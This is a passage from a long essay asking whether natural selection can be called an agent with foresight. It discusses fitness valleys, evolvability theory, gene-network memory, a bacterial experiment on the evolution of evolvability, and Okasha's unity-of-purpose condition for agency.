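Sex complicates the calculation because recombination can bring together mutations from different individuals, but can also break up the useful pair once it exists (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010, *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*). *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* reports that random variation in the bodies of genetically identical organisms speeds up the crossing of fitness valleys.

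Ochs and Desai also consider a population that can take either an immediate gain that leads to a dead end or a harmful step that leads to a bigger gain. They find that populations of intermediate size are the "greediest", meaning the most likely to take the immediate gain. In smaller populations, the harmful mutation is more likely to spread by chance because selection is too weak to stop it. In larger ones, a double mutant, with both the harmful mutation and the one that produces the bigger gain, can appear while the immediate gain is still spreading, and then outcompete it. They call taking this second route "farsighted", but nothing in their model involves foresight.

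### What selection can learn

A search without foresight could still be powerful, and computer scientists have tried to establish how powerful. In Leslie Valiant's model, published in 2009, an organism is a rule that turns conditions into responses. Its fitness is how well its responses match, on average, those of an ideal rule that gives the best response to every condition. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) explains that each step takes the fittest from a small pool of mutants of the current organism. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if a single way of representing and mutating organisms will lead to any rule in the class, using a plausible amount of time and a plausible population size.

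Suppose an animal should flee only when it notices both a shadow and a silence, each of which occurs independently half the time. An animal that always flees is right 25 per cent of the time. One that flees from every shadow is right 75 per cent of the time, and one that waits for both signs is always right. Each step towards the ideal rule brings an immediate gain. According to *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009), Valiant's initial analysis showed that "and" rules like this one, and the corresponding "or" rules, are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common.

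Other rules are easy to learn but impossible to evolve in this sense. Suppose there are 100 signs, each present half the time, and the animal should flee when an odd number of ten particular signs are present. An animal that ignores even one of the ten is right exactly half the time, because adding or removing that sign changes the correct answer without changing the animal's response. An animal that tracks nine of the ten is therefore no fitter than one that guesses at random, so selection can't favour it. A student given individual cases with the correct answers could treat them as equations and usually identify the ten signs from little more than 100 cases. Valiant showed that rules of this kind are not evolvable.

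The student does better because the feedback is more detailed. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) notes that selection's only feedback is a total over all of an organism's experiences. The number of offspring reflects a whole life and doesn't show which decisions went wrong. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability in Valiant's model is equivalent to a restricted form of learning, in which the learner never sees individual cases and can only ask how closely a proposed rule agrees with the correct answers overall.

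Feldman proved that if such a learner can succeed, then some way of representing and mutating organisms lets selection succeed too. The proof constructs this scheme from the learning algorithm, so success may depend largely on cleverly designed mutations. Real copying errors in DNA needn't resemble them. The theory is also incomplete. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) reports that nobody has a conclusive proof about majority rules, in which an organism responds when most of the relevant signs are present, and investigates them by simulation instead.

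### Genes as gamblers

In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) ask what algorithm could have produced all of life in three and a half billion years. Their answer depends on sex, whereas Valiant's organisms don't mate. They show that when selection is weak, the standard equations for a sexual population are identical to those of a repeated game between genes. In a set of slides, co-author Papadimitriou (2014) describes the genes as the players and the alleles, the variants available at each position, as their strategies. Every player receives the same payoff, the fitness of the organism. An allele's frequency is the probability that its gene plays it.

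The genes play by a method that researchers in several fields have discovered independently, the multiplicative weights update algorithm. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) explains it with football bets. A gambler listens to a panel of experts and gives each one's advice a weight, then adjusts the weights after every match according to how well the experts did. In the long run the gambler does nearly as well as the best expert, without having known at the start who that would be. If expert i has weight dᵢ and earns a payoff of ℓᵢ, the new weight is

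dᵢ′ = dᵢ(1 + ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ dⱼ(1 + ηℓⱼ)

where η sets how strongly the gambler reacts. *Making the most of potential* shows that as η grows without limit, this becomes exactly the frequency rule for natural selection.

The algorithm is also a compromise between going with the best option so far and keeping several in play, and Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) compares this to holding a diversified portfolio. In a closely related version that starts with equal weights, the weights at every stage are those that maximise

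average total payoff so far + (1/η) × entropy

Here entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. With weak selection η is small, so diversity counts for a lot. Suppose one of two alleles has a 1 per cent advantage and each starts at 50 per cent. After 100 generations the better one has reached only 73 per cent. But the total payoff keeps growing while the weight on entropy stays the same, so after 500 generations the better allele is above 99 per cent. In a constant environment, the algorithm only delays the loss of diversity. The title of a reply, *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014), states the opposite conclusion about the same algorithm.

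Meir and Parkes (2015) later showed, in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, that even without weak selection the match holds for the frequency of each allele, whatever combinations the alleles occur in. But they also concluded that the match implies nothing about the population's make-up beyond what already follows from the fact that the population settles down.

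Edhan and Hellman (2025), in *Game changing mutation*, object that Chastain and colleagues never proved that the population settles down or that its fitness always rises. They prove both for a related model, in which each genotype has a fixed fitness and the alleles of different genes combine independently. The earlier example where shuffling lowered mean fitness didn't meet the second condition, because A and B started out together more often than chance would put them. The population in Edhan and Hellman's model always ends up with a single genotype that no change to one gene would improve, though it may not be the best genotype available.

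Suppose AB has a fitness of 1.2, ab has 1, and the mixed pairs have 0.5. If A and B each make up 30 per cent of the alleles, an organism with A has an average fitness of 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.71, and one with a has 0.85. A and B therefore both decline, and the population ends up all ab. Without sex, AB organisms would pass on both alleles together and take over. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a new mutation adds a strategy to the game, but it has a lasting effect only if a single change can then improve the existing genotype. A mutation that would help only alongside another that isn't yet available leaves the population where it was, so a mutation in this model can't spread just because it would make a later one useful.

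IST Austria also reports a caution from the biologist Nick Barton and colleagues that selection has several mathematically equivalent descriptions. Physicists can likewise describe a thrown ball's motion by Newton's laws or by the principle that its path minimises a quantity called action. The ball follows that path without comparing it with others, and the formula above can hold without genes weighing fitness against diversity.

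### Is natural selection the whole algorithm?

These results rest on the assumption that the algorithm of evolution is known, and mostly concern what it can do. Watson (2012) questions that assumption in *Is Evolution by Natural Selection the Algorithm of Biological Evolution?*. Watson accepts that natural selection happens and that adaptation depends on it, but argues that an algorithm made up entirely of one operation can still be more than that operation.

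A list of numbers can be sorted by comparing two at a time and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, comparing neighbours, and can need 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000. Merge sort halves the list, sorts each half the same way and then merges them, which takes about 10,000 comparisons. Somebody who understood comparing and swapping would still not know how merge sort works. Earlier results determine which numbers it compares next, and it applies itself to smaller and smaller parts of the list.

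Watson finds counterparts of both features in biology. Animals that evolve a preference for certain habitats change which others they meet and compete with, and so change how selection later acts on them. In one model that Watson cites, selection between individuals made the groups they founded smaller, which increased co-operation. Such a change could matter to the doomed population of co-operators and defectors, where everybody shared everything. Selection has also acted on larger and larger units as cells that once reproduced alone became parts of bodies.

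One could reply that all of this is still natural selection, given the right conditions. Watson has some sympathy with this reply, but argues that anyone could say the same of comparing and swapping, and that "the right conditions" would then hide most of the algorithm. This is a fair point about how much Lewontin's three conditions explain, but it doesn't show that ordinary selection is insufficient. Watson claims only that its sufficiency is unclear. A more structured algorithm also wouldn't have to involve planning. Merge sort, for example, is fast because of the order in which it makes its comparisons, and it doesn't predict their results.

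### Selection without reproduction

Rudy Arthur proposes a different revision in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, arguing that building on earlier successes is essential and that reproduction is only one way to do it. Arthur starts with a lock that opens on a line from *Hamlet* (an example of Dawkins's). It has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each wheel stuck when it reached the right letter, the lock would open in a minute or two, or in about ten minutes if the letters had to fall into place in a fixed order. In these faster cases, a single lock builds on earlier successes without reproducing.

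Adding more searchers helps a random search much less than keeping partial successes does. A billion random trials should be enough to find a particular sequence of about six letters. If a billion people each made a billion trials, they could expect to find a sequence of about 12 letters.

Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection. Something must have features that vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must be slow enough for gains to survive until further gains can build on them. A population that meets Lewontin's conditions meets these too. Pando, a quaking aspen that covers about 40 hectares with stems from one root system, also meets them. New stems come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones, and those in good spots live longer, so the grove becomes denser where it grows well. If new stems could come up anywhere, a good patch would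 have no special tendency to fill up. Gravel falling through finer and finer sieves doesn't qualify, because the stones never change.

The lock makes the search look easier than it often is, because every correct letter sticks as soon as it appears. If letters stuck only in correct pairs, each pair would take an average of 676 spins, compared with 26 for a single letter. A harmful intermediate step creates the same difficulty. Arthur's model shows how fast selection can be when each step helps immediately, but not how often this happens in living things.

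Arthur also counts the training of neural networks as cumulative selection. Training fits the idea of random variation only loosely, because the usual method calculates which small change would reduce the error on a sample of data, and the randomness comes mainly from the choice of sample. Arthur concedes that the account may apply to too many processes, but declines to call them all learning, noting that people don't learn French by saying random things to French speakers until they get a reply.

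### Does trial in the world count?

Natural selection is a search if a search is any process that generates candidates and keeps those that do well by some standard. The growth of an aspen grove is also a search by this definition, so this kind of search does little to distinguish agents from other things. Garrabrant's definition of agent-like structure requires planning, but nothing in natural selection predicts what a variant will do.

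A defender of the view that evolution is an agent could apply Popper's remark to lineages, with individuals as the hypotheses that die in the lineage's stead. In a population of a million, a bad mutation usually kills only a few individuals, and the lineage survives. An agent's planning can also include trials in the real world. A farmer who sows a new wheat in one field before sowing the whole farm is testing it in real soil, and the farmer is still an agent.

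The farmer, however, uses the test field to predict what will happen in the others, and can reject the wheat even if it yields well, perhaps because it exhausts the soil. A lineage has no separate decision after the test, because a mutant passes by leaving more offspring, which is also how it spreads. The defectors described earlier pass this test in every generation, although simple arithmetic is enough to predict that their success will drive the population extinct. The deaths of individuals can save the lineage from a harmful mutation only when the harm falls mainly on those who carry it and appears soon enough.

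Campbell's view of thought suggests a different defence. If people also generate ideas blindly and keep the good ones, then human planning is itself variation and selection, and it may seem arbitrary to deny that a lineage plans too. This is a plausible account of where ideas come from, but planners select ideas by what they expect them to achieve. A chess player can therefore choose a move that loses a pawn for a later advantage, while a mutation that lowers fitness by 5 per cent can spread only by luck.

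## Can evolution prepare for environments that have not yet come?

Natural selection cannot favour a mutation because it will be useful later, but it can affect which mutations a lineage is likely to produce. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that proves useful its evolvability. Two lineages of bacteria may grow equally well today, although one needs a single mutation to resist a certain drug and the other needs three. If the drug arrives, the first is more likely to survive, and its descendants will inherit most of the genome that left it one mutation from resistance. If such drugs keep coming and going, the lineages that last may be those that gain and lose resistance easily.

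The past of a lineage like that would affect where it searches next, which cannot happen in desert plants with a fixed mix of seeds. Wagner (2022) found little experimental evidence that selection had favoured evolvability itself. Much of the early support came from computer models.

### Familiar problems in new combinations

Some bodies turn random mutations into useful changes surprisingly often. In an embryo's limb bud, for example, a change in the concentration of a growth hormone can alter bones, muscles, blood vessels and nerves together, so a longer leg doesn't need a separate mutation for each. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call this facilitated variation. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) used simulations in *Facilitated Variation* to find out how selection could produce it.

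They evolved populations of 5,000 small logic circuits, each with four inputs and one output. A circuit's genome specified its wiring, and its fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right output. In some populations the goal stayed the same, for example to switch on whenever inputs x and y differed or inputs w and z differed. In other populations the goal changed every 20 generations, but only by swapping one part, for example from "x and y differ" to "x and y are the same".

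After a few thousand generations of changing goals, the circuits often adapted to the return of an old goal within a single generation, through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a constant goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt when their goal changed. The circuits that had evolved under changing goals had a few positions in their genomes where one mutation rewired one part of the circuit without changing the rest. Parter and colleagues call these positions genetic triggers.

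These results show only memory, but Parter and colleagues then set goals that no circuit had met and made the two kinds of population compete from equal numbers. Descendants of the circuits with a varied past took over in about 75 per cent of runs when the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, and in about 70 per cent when one of the parts was unfamiliar. When the goal was a random rule that didn't divide into parts like these, each side won about half the time. In a similar test, RNA molecules that had evolved to fold into changing shapes won 68 per cent of runs when the new shape recombined familiar parts, but had no significant advantage when a part was unfamiliar.

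The flexible circuits usually had more components than the task required. When Parter and colleagues held the goal constant and slightly penalised large circuits, the flexibility fell sharply within a few tens of generations. Selection therefore maintained the flexibility only while the goals kept changing.

### How a gene network can store past environments

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, propose that learning theory can explain results of this kind. A learner makes many small adjustments in response to experience, and these build up into knowledge that guides its later behaviour. They think the small adjustments that selection makes can do the same. A likely place for this knowledge is the network of genes that raise or lower one another's activity.

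*Evolutionary Connectionism* describes how such a network comes to reflect its past. If selection favours two traits together, it also favours genetic links that make them vary together, while if it favours one and opposes the other, it favours links that make them vary in opposite directions. A common rule for training artificial neural networks likewise strengthens the connection between units that are active at the same time.

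A small invented network shows what these links can do. An insect has two genes for antennae, two for wings and two for a tail. A feature develops properly only if both its genes are on, and is cleanly absent only if both are off. The insect's ancestors lived by turns in three environments. The best body had all three features in one environment, antennae and wings but no tail in another, and antennae and a tail but no wings in the last. Let the link between two genes be the number of environments in which their best states matched, minus the number in which they differed:

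| Pair of genes | Matched | Differed | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for the same feature | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Antennae and wings | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Antennae and tail | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Wings and tail | 1 | 2 | −1 |

During development, each gene receives a push from the other five. A gene that is on pushes by the value of the link, and a gene that is off pushes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A gene turns on if the pushes it receives add up to a positive number and off if they add up to a negative one. Suppose an embryo that should have all three features starts with one antenna gene off by mistake. That gene gets +3 from its partner and +1 from each of the four wing and tail genes, for a total of +7, so it turns on and the embryo recovers the right pattern. *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development* describes this ability in associative memories,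 networks that reproduce a stored pattern when they start from a noisy version of it.

Suppose a new environment favours antennae alone. The ancestors had antennae, and some lacked wings and some lacked tails, but none lacked both. An antenna gene gets +3 from its partner and −1 from each of the four genes that are off, so its total is −1 and it turns off. The network cannot build the new body because antennae happened to occur with wings, and with tails, in most past environments. If the weak links disappeared, only the +3 would remain and the antennae would stay on.

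*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) reports the same failure and remedy in a larger simulation. The simulated insects had four features, and selection favoured three bodies in turn, from a family of eight. When the environment changed every two generations, the network settled on a compromise that matched none of the three. When each environment lasted four million generations, the network kept the first body and never acquired the others. At intermediate rates it produced all three and, less often, three new combinations. But as evolution continued, the network became better at producing the old bodies and worse at producing new ones.

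In machine learning this is called overfitting. A program memorises its training examples, including their accidental details, and does worse on new cases. Programmers often prevent it by penalising complicated models. When Kouvaris and colleagues put a small penalty on each link between genes, the network evolved to produce all eight bodies, though selection had favoured only three. Random fluctuations in the environment also helped, but much less. When the penalty was too large, the network learned nothing.

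The simulation followed a single genotype, with no competing lineages, and accepted a mutation only if it raised fitness at that moment. The links spread because they helped in the current environment, and they outlasted that environment because they changed much more slowly than the rest of the genome. Evolvability was therefore a by-product of immediate advantages and a fitness penalty that happened to favour simple networks. It isn't clear how often the penalties in real cells fall within the right range.

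These networks also need a mutation, or a different starting state, to bring back an old body. *On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity* presents a model in which a sensor gene responds to the environment and switches the network from one stored body to another without a mutation. Here the individual organism retrieves the memory, as a seed might respond to a cue about the weather.

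### Inheriting an estimate of the weather

A lineage could also store recent experience without changing its DNA sequence. In 2016 BingKan Xue and Stanislas Leibler proposed a mechanism in which offspring become slightly more likely to develop as their parent did. In the earlier example of desert plants, wet types survive only in wet years and dry types only in dry ones. Suppose all the plants have the same genes, but each also inherits the share of its seeds that will be wet types. Before passing this share on, a wet type moves it 2 per cent of the way towards 100 per cent, and a dry type moves it 2 per cent of the way towards zero.

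After a wet year only wet types are alive, so every plant makes the same upward adjustment. The share becomes a running average of the weather, with recent years weighted most heavily. If 70 per cent of years are wet and the share starts at 50 per cent, it will reach about 67 per cent on average after a century and later stay mostly within about five points of 70. If the climate then dries until only 30 per cent of years are wet, the share gets halfway to its new level in about 34 years.

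This happens without mutation or competition between genotypes. Selection still supplies the information, because the survivors' type reflects the weather only if the weather killed the others. The example simplifies by assuming that the wrong type always dies. If some survived, they would pass on the opposite adjustment. The plants would also need a way to inherit the number, perhaps through chemical marks that cells copy along with their DNA.

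The share is a better candidate for a belief about rain than the genotype frequencies, because experience revises it directly and it determines what the next generation of seeds will be like. But the plants can use it only to set their mix of seeds.

### Bacteria that had to keep changing

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey tested whether competition between lineages could make them better at evolving. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in unshaken glass vials for three years. One type makes extra cellulose and forms a mat at the surface of the broth, where there is oxygen. Another type makes no cellulose but can live in a mat made by others. Each type creates conditions that favour the other, because mats give the non-producers a place to grow, and non-producers on their own use up the oxygen below the surface.

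Each lineage began with mat-formers. After six days the researchers spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for a colony of non-producers. If they found one, they used it to start a new vial, and three days later they looked for mat-formers. Since every vial began with one type, the other had to arise by mutation each time. If a lineage failed to produce it, the researchers declared that lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. They ran four separate groups of eight lineages.

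One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, a lineage took over after a mutation disabled a DNA-repair gene. Losing the gene raised the genome-wide mutation rate about 300-fold in one group and 350-fold in the other. In the last group, which went through 80 switches, a lineage took over without an increase in its genome-wide mutation rate. Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in this group and traced the lineage's success to one gene.

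The protein from this gene breaks down a signal that turns on cellulose production, so a non-producer can become a mat-former by losing the gene's function. Mutations in many other genes could also cause a switch, but some were hard to reverse. A lineage that became a non-producer by breaking its cellulose machinery might never make a mat again. Mutations in the crucial gene were easy to undo because of a sequence near its start, where the seven DNA letters GGTGCCC are followed by another GGTG. If the two strands of DNA separate and rejoin out of step, the cell can duplicate the seven letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and the gene stops working. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene. Gaining two more copies also repairs it, because the three extra copies then add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

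Extra copies make further slips more likely. One extra copy raised the rate of these mutations about 150-fold, and with five the rate was more than 10,000 times that of the original bacteria. Gains and losses of this sequence accounted for 186 of the group's 520 recorded switches. They coincided with a fall in extinctions, from 26 per cent of lineages per switch to 10 per cent. If the extinction rate stayed constant, a lineage would have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving ten switches at 26 per cent and a 35 per cent chance at 10 per cent.

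The site took many steps to evolve. Mutations repeatedly weakened the gene, and others then compensated by making the cell read it more often, eventually 30 times as often as before. Frequent reading makes DNA more likely to slip, so such mutations were already happening at this site at three times the original rate before the lineage had any extra copies. Each step spread through its vial because it produced the type that selection favoured in that vial at the time.

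In a further test, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a mat-former with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only a day for each switch. Most lineages became non-producers on the first day, usually by losing the extra copy. Every lineage that lost it failed to switch back on the second day and went extinct. Lineages that had gained copies instead could continue. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. Both kinds of mutation produced non-producers on the first day, so only competition over a longer period could favour one kind over the other.

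### What the experiment establishes

Barnett and colleagues describe evolution as blind, and conclude that selection among lineages can build their history into the genome so that mutation appears to anticipate change. Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), a press release, goes further by presenting the results as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. Rainey himself was more careful in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025), referring to mechanisms that "seem to confer evolutionary foresight" without violating the principles of evolution.

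A later review, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, treats the experiment as proof that evolvability can itself evolve and needn't be a by-product of other changes. The experiment does seem to show that this is possible, but it is harder to know how often it happens in nature. Only one of the four groups evolved the mutable site, and the researchers enforced the extinctions and supplied the replacements. They estimate that all four groups would have died out early if successful lineages had not been allowed to replace failed ones.

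They call these conditions contrived, but think that disease-causing bacteria face similar ones when an immune system repeatedly attacks them and only a few cells survive. Many such bacteria have short repeated DNA sequences that mutate easily, in genes that affect how the cell interacts with its surroundings. This is good circumstantial evidence, because the experiment produced the same kind of sites under the kind of selection biologists had suspected of producing them.

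A general rise in mutation rate is much easier to explain. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that six of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, and that most of these lineages later evolved lower rates. According to the experiment's website, The LTEE, harmful mutations prevent most cells with high mutation rates from leaving lasting descendants, but new cells of this kind keep arising. Occasionally one also produces a beneficial mutation, and in bacteria that don't exchange genes, the high mutation rate then spreads with that mutation. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that populations can become more evolvable in several ways.

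Lineages with more potential to adapt can also win without any history of repeated challenges. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in the same *E. coli* experiment were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. Two of the eventual winners were at first less fit than two strains that later died out. The winners' early mutations happened to leave more room for improvement, and selection could favor that potential only after the improvements had appeared.

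### Can noise make selection patient?

*Fruit of Preterition*, a 2026 essay from a research mentoring programme, makes a more general argument that evolution can favour the long term. Genetic drift is stronger in small populations, and as a rule of thumb, selection can reliably act on a fitness difference s only if s multiplied by the population size N is at least 1. Suppose a mutation costs its bearers s in the short term but gives their lineage a larger benefit b over the long term, perhaps because they adapt faster when conditions change. According to the essay, selection can favour the mutation if

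1/b ≤ N ≤ 1/s

If the mutation's harm to fitness is 1 in 100,000 and its benefit is 1 in 1,000, the population would have to be between 1,000 and 100,000. A population that size is too small for selection to remove the mutation because of its harm, but large enough for selection to act on the benefit. The essay calls this long-sighted tendency hyperopia. Its author calls the derivation very heuristic and expects spectacular cases to be uncommon in nature.

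The upper limit is doubtful, because a harmful mutation can also spread in a very large population. Suppose it lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent, the environment changes every 100 generations, and after each change its carriers gain 20 per cent on their rivals by adapting faster. They fall behind by about 10 per cent between changes, but gain almost 9 per cent over the whole cycle. In a population of a billion, selection would easily act on the 0.1 per cent disadvantage, but the carriers would still spread once they were common enough to be unlikely to die out by chance. Whether they spread depends on how much they lose before the next change, and doesn't require random drift.

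The essay's clearest example is bet-hedging, but the noise that favours it comes from the environment and is different from drift. A drought kills all the seeds suited to wet years at once, so its effect does not average out in a larger population. Bet-hedging can therefore evolve in populations far too large for drift to matter.

Another of the essay's examples compares tribes that live in a rich garden with tribes that live on a poor heath. Garden-dwellers multiply tenfold in 99 generations out of 100 and are wiped out in the other. Heath-dwellers always multiply by 1.1. The heath is the only safe choice in the long run, and the two strategies can coexist for a while if each has its own territory. But if they start in equal numbers and compete for the same space, which holds a million individuals, the expected number of heath-dwellers falls below one within seven generations, and the chance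 of a disaster in the garden by then is only about 7 per cent. The garden-dwellers would usually take over and then be wiped out. The heath strategy succeeds only if its followers survive until the disaster comes, and in this case separate territories protect them much better than noise would.

### A future unlike the past

Human forecasters also extrapolate from the past, so evolution's reliance on repetition doesn't rule out foresight. The simulated circuits even handled some goals that none of their ancestors had encountered. Lineages can have foresight if it means being better prepared for certain new situations because of earlier ones.

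People usually take preparation to involve predicting what will come. The schedule in Barnett and colleagues' experiment was perfectly regular, so anyone who knew it could have said what each vial would require next, but the bacteria made no use of the timing. Their mutable site slipped in both directions whatever the day, producing many cells of a type that was not yet useful. The lineage was therefore ready for both conditions without predicting which would come next.

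Foresight also usually allows an agent to give up something now for a later gain. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) treats this ability as central to goal-directed behaviour and adds that a system can acquire the knowledge it needs through experience. The bacterial lineage had acquired something from experience, but it made no such sacrifice, because every switching mutation was useful in the vial where it arose. Bet-hedging comes closer, because it lowers a lineage's average growth but makes the lineage safer.

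An environment with nothing in common with the past would remove most of these advantages. The circuits' varied history gave them no advantage when the goal was a random rule. Bacteria facing an antibiotic that had nothing to do with cellulose would gain little from a site that mutates 10,000 times as fast as before, because most of the extra mutations would only turn mat production on and off. They might still benefit indirectly. Barnett and colleagues found additional mutations in 21 per cent of switches caused by the repeated sequence in the six-day phase, against 6 per cent of other switches, probably because bacteria that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways. But that helps only while the bacteria still have to switch.

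Preparation can even make adaptation harder. Suppose a new environment favoured insects with one antenna gene on and the other off. In the network with only strong links, each antenna gene would push the other towards its own state, so the two would end up both on or both off. An insect without these links could reach the new body by changing a single gene. Parter and colleagues likewise found that circuits evolved under changing goals adapted to some random goals more slowly than circuits evolved under a single goal.

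In all these cases, stored information about the past affects the search by making some candidates more likely to arise, which can't be said of the lizard's skin or the cactus's genome. An agent with a world model would also use this information to judge candidates before trying them, whereas the bacteria were tested only by growing in the next vial.

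## Which entity would the agent be?

In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, one gene kept mutating, cells started or stopped forming mats, and whole lineages survived or went extinct. An agent in those vials could be the gene, the cell or the lineage. These have different boundaries and do different things, so the claim that evolution is an agent is vague until we specify which entity we mean. For any candidate, we should be able to say where it ends and its surroundings begin, what it senses and what it does.

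### Genes and organisms

An organism is easy to see as an agent. A bacterium, for example, has a membrane, receptors that detect food and a means of swimming towards it. Genes are a much harder case. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha points out that genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour, so the case for treating them as agents depends entirely on adaptations at the level of the gene.

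Wilson gives the example of the red fire ant. Some workers behead queens that have two copies of one variant of a gene called Gp-9, and they probably recognise these queens by smell. The killers carry a rival variant, which becomes more common as a result. We could describe the rival variant as an agent that eliminates its competitor, but it is the ants that detect and kill the queens. The variant would also have an odd boundary, because its copies are spread across thousands of separate ants and have no contact with one another. Wilson doubts that we need a gene-level agent here, since attacking the queens is a trait of whole ants.

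### Unity of purpose

Even an organism may not be a single agent if its parts work against each other. Okasha therefore requires unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits have all evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, usually its fitness. He compares this with human agency, which requires a person's goals to fit together reasonably well and their actions to further those goals. If someone's goals and actions are too inconsistent, we can't say what they are trying to achieve.

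Okasha's test case in the 2018 book is a kind of male sterility in flowering plants. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, have their own genes, which most plants pass on through their seeds but not through their pollen. Some of these genes stop a plant from making pollen. Suppose a normal plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fertilises another 100 seeds on other plants. A plant without pollen has resources to spare and produces 110 seeds. A mitochondrial gene gets into all of a plant's own seeds, so stopping pollen production gives it 110 copies instead of 100. A gene in the cell nucleus gets into half of the seeds the plant produces and half of those it fathers, which makes 100 copies from a normal plant but only 55 from a plant without pollen.

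The conflict grows as sterility spreads. When half the plants make no pollen, the other half father all the seeds. A normal plant then passes on 155 copies of a nuclear gene, nearly three times as many as a sterile plant, so selection strongly favours any nuclear gene that restores pollen. But the mitochondrial gene still has its 10 per cent advantage, as long as enough pollen reaches every flower. Okasha concludes that male sterility can't be a goal of the plant, though we can treat it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes.

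In his later paper he adds conflicts in animals. Some male fruit flies of the species *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome that prevents them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer sperm, but all of them carry the X. The conflict can also be with another species. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it, allowing the fluke to complete its life cycle.

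A single gene variant can have different interests in different bodies. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) describes David Haig's theory about genes that make a fetus take more from its mother. If the fetus inherited the variant from its mother, taking too much may leave fewer copies of the variant in her later offspring. If it inherited the variant from its father, and the mother's later offspring have other fathers, the variant loses few or no copies. Selection can therefore favour a variant that is active when it comes from the father and less active or silent when it comes from the mother. Most of the data fit this theory.

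Okasha thinks that organisms usually suppress such conflicts well enough to be treated as agents. For example, cell division normally gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of getting into a sperm or egg. Most species also inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which prevents conflict between the mitochondria of two parents but causes the conflict over pollen.

Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. If every trait had to serve the same goal, hardly any organism would qualify as an agent, and neither would people, whom we treat as agents even though their aims are often disordered. Okasha allows some disunity, but Wilson then sees nothing that forces us to treat the plant's genes as agents instead of the plant. We could just as well say that the plant tolerates male sterility.

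Wilson is right that the condition doesn't supply a cut-off, but the two descriptions of the plant aren't equally useful. Counting copies separately for the two sets of genes gives us a reason to look for nuclear genes that restore pollen, while saying that the plant merely tolerates sterility gives us no particular reason to expect them. We can also compare degrees of unity. Most of a fruit fly's traits help it to reproduce even if its X chromosome destroys half of its sperm, and a candidate whose main traits all served different ends would be much less unified.

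How we draw an organism's boundary also matters. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* (2026) proposes drawing it around things with a common interest in fitness, rather than everything that keeps the body working. On this view, a microbe that helps an animal's body work but gains no fitness from living in it would not be part of the individual.

### The cheetah and the gazelle

Okasha applies his condition of unity of purpose to evolved organisms, and he thinks that treating selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. We can still ask whether evolution as a whole would meet the condition. In *God's Utility Function*, from *River Out of Eden*, Dawkins (1995) imagines an engineer who examines living things to work out what their designer wanted. A cheetah's teeth, claws, eyes and leg muscles suggest a designer who wanted gazelles to die, while a gazelle's body suggests a rival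 designer who wanted gazelles to live and cheetahs to starve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) makes the same argument about foxes and rabbits in *An Alien God*, noting that nobody designs a toaster oven with one part that brings electricity to the coils and another that blocks it.

But opposing parts can serve a single purpose. The biceps bends the arm and the triceps straightens it, and a football coach may divide a squad into two teams for a practice match. Selection favoured both muscles because animals that had both could control their limbs and left more young. Cheetahs and gazelles, by contrast, each became fast because the faster members of their own species left more young, not because of any success the two species shared.

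Dawkins concludes that natural selection maximises the survival of DNA in both the cheetah and the gazelle. But, as with rival genes in one population, this isn't a shared goal, because the cheetah's DNA benefits from a kill and the gazelle's from an escape.

### Would a single lineage do better?

Yudkowsky concludes that there are as many evolutions as reproducing populations. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he adds that within each species, evolution has only one standard, inclusive fitness, and that even survival counts only if it helps reproduction. Someone could therefore drop the claim that evolution as a whole is an agent and say that the gazelle lineage is one agent and the cheetah lineage another.

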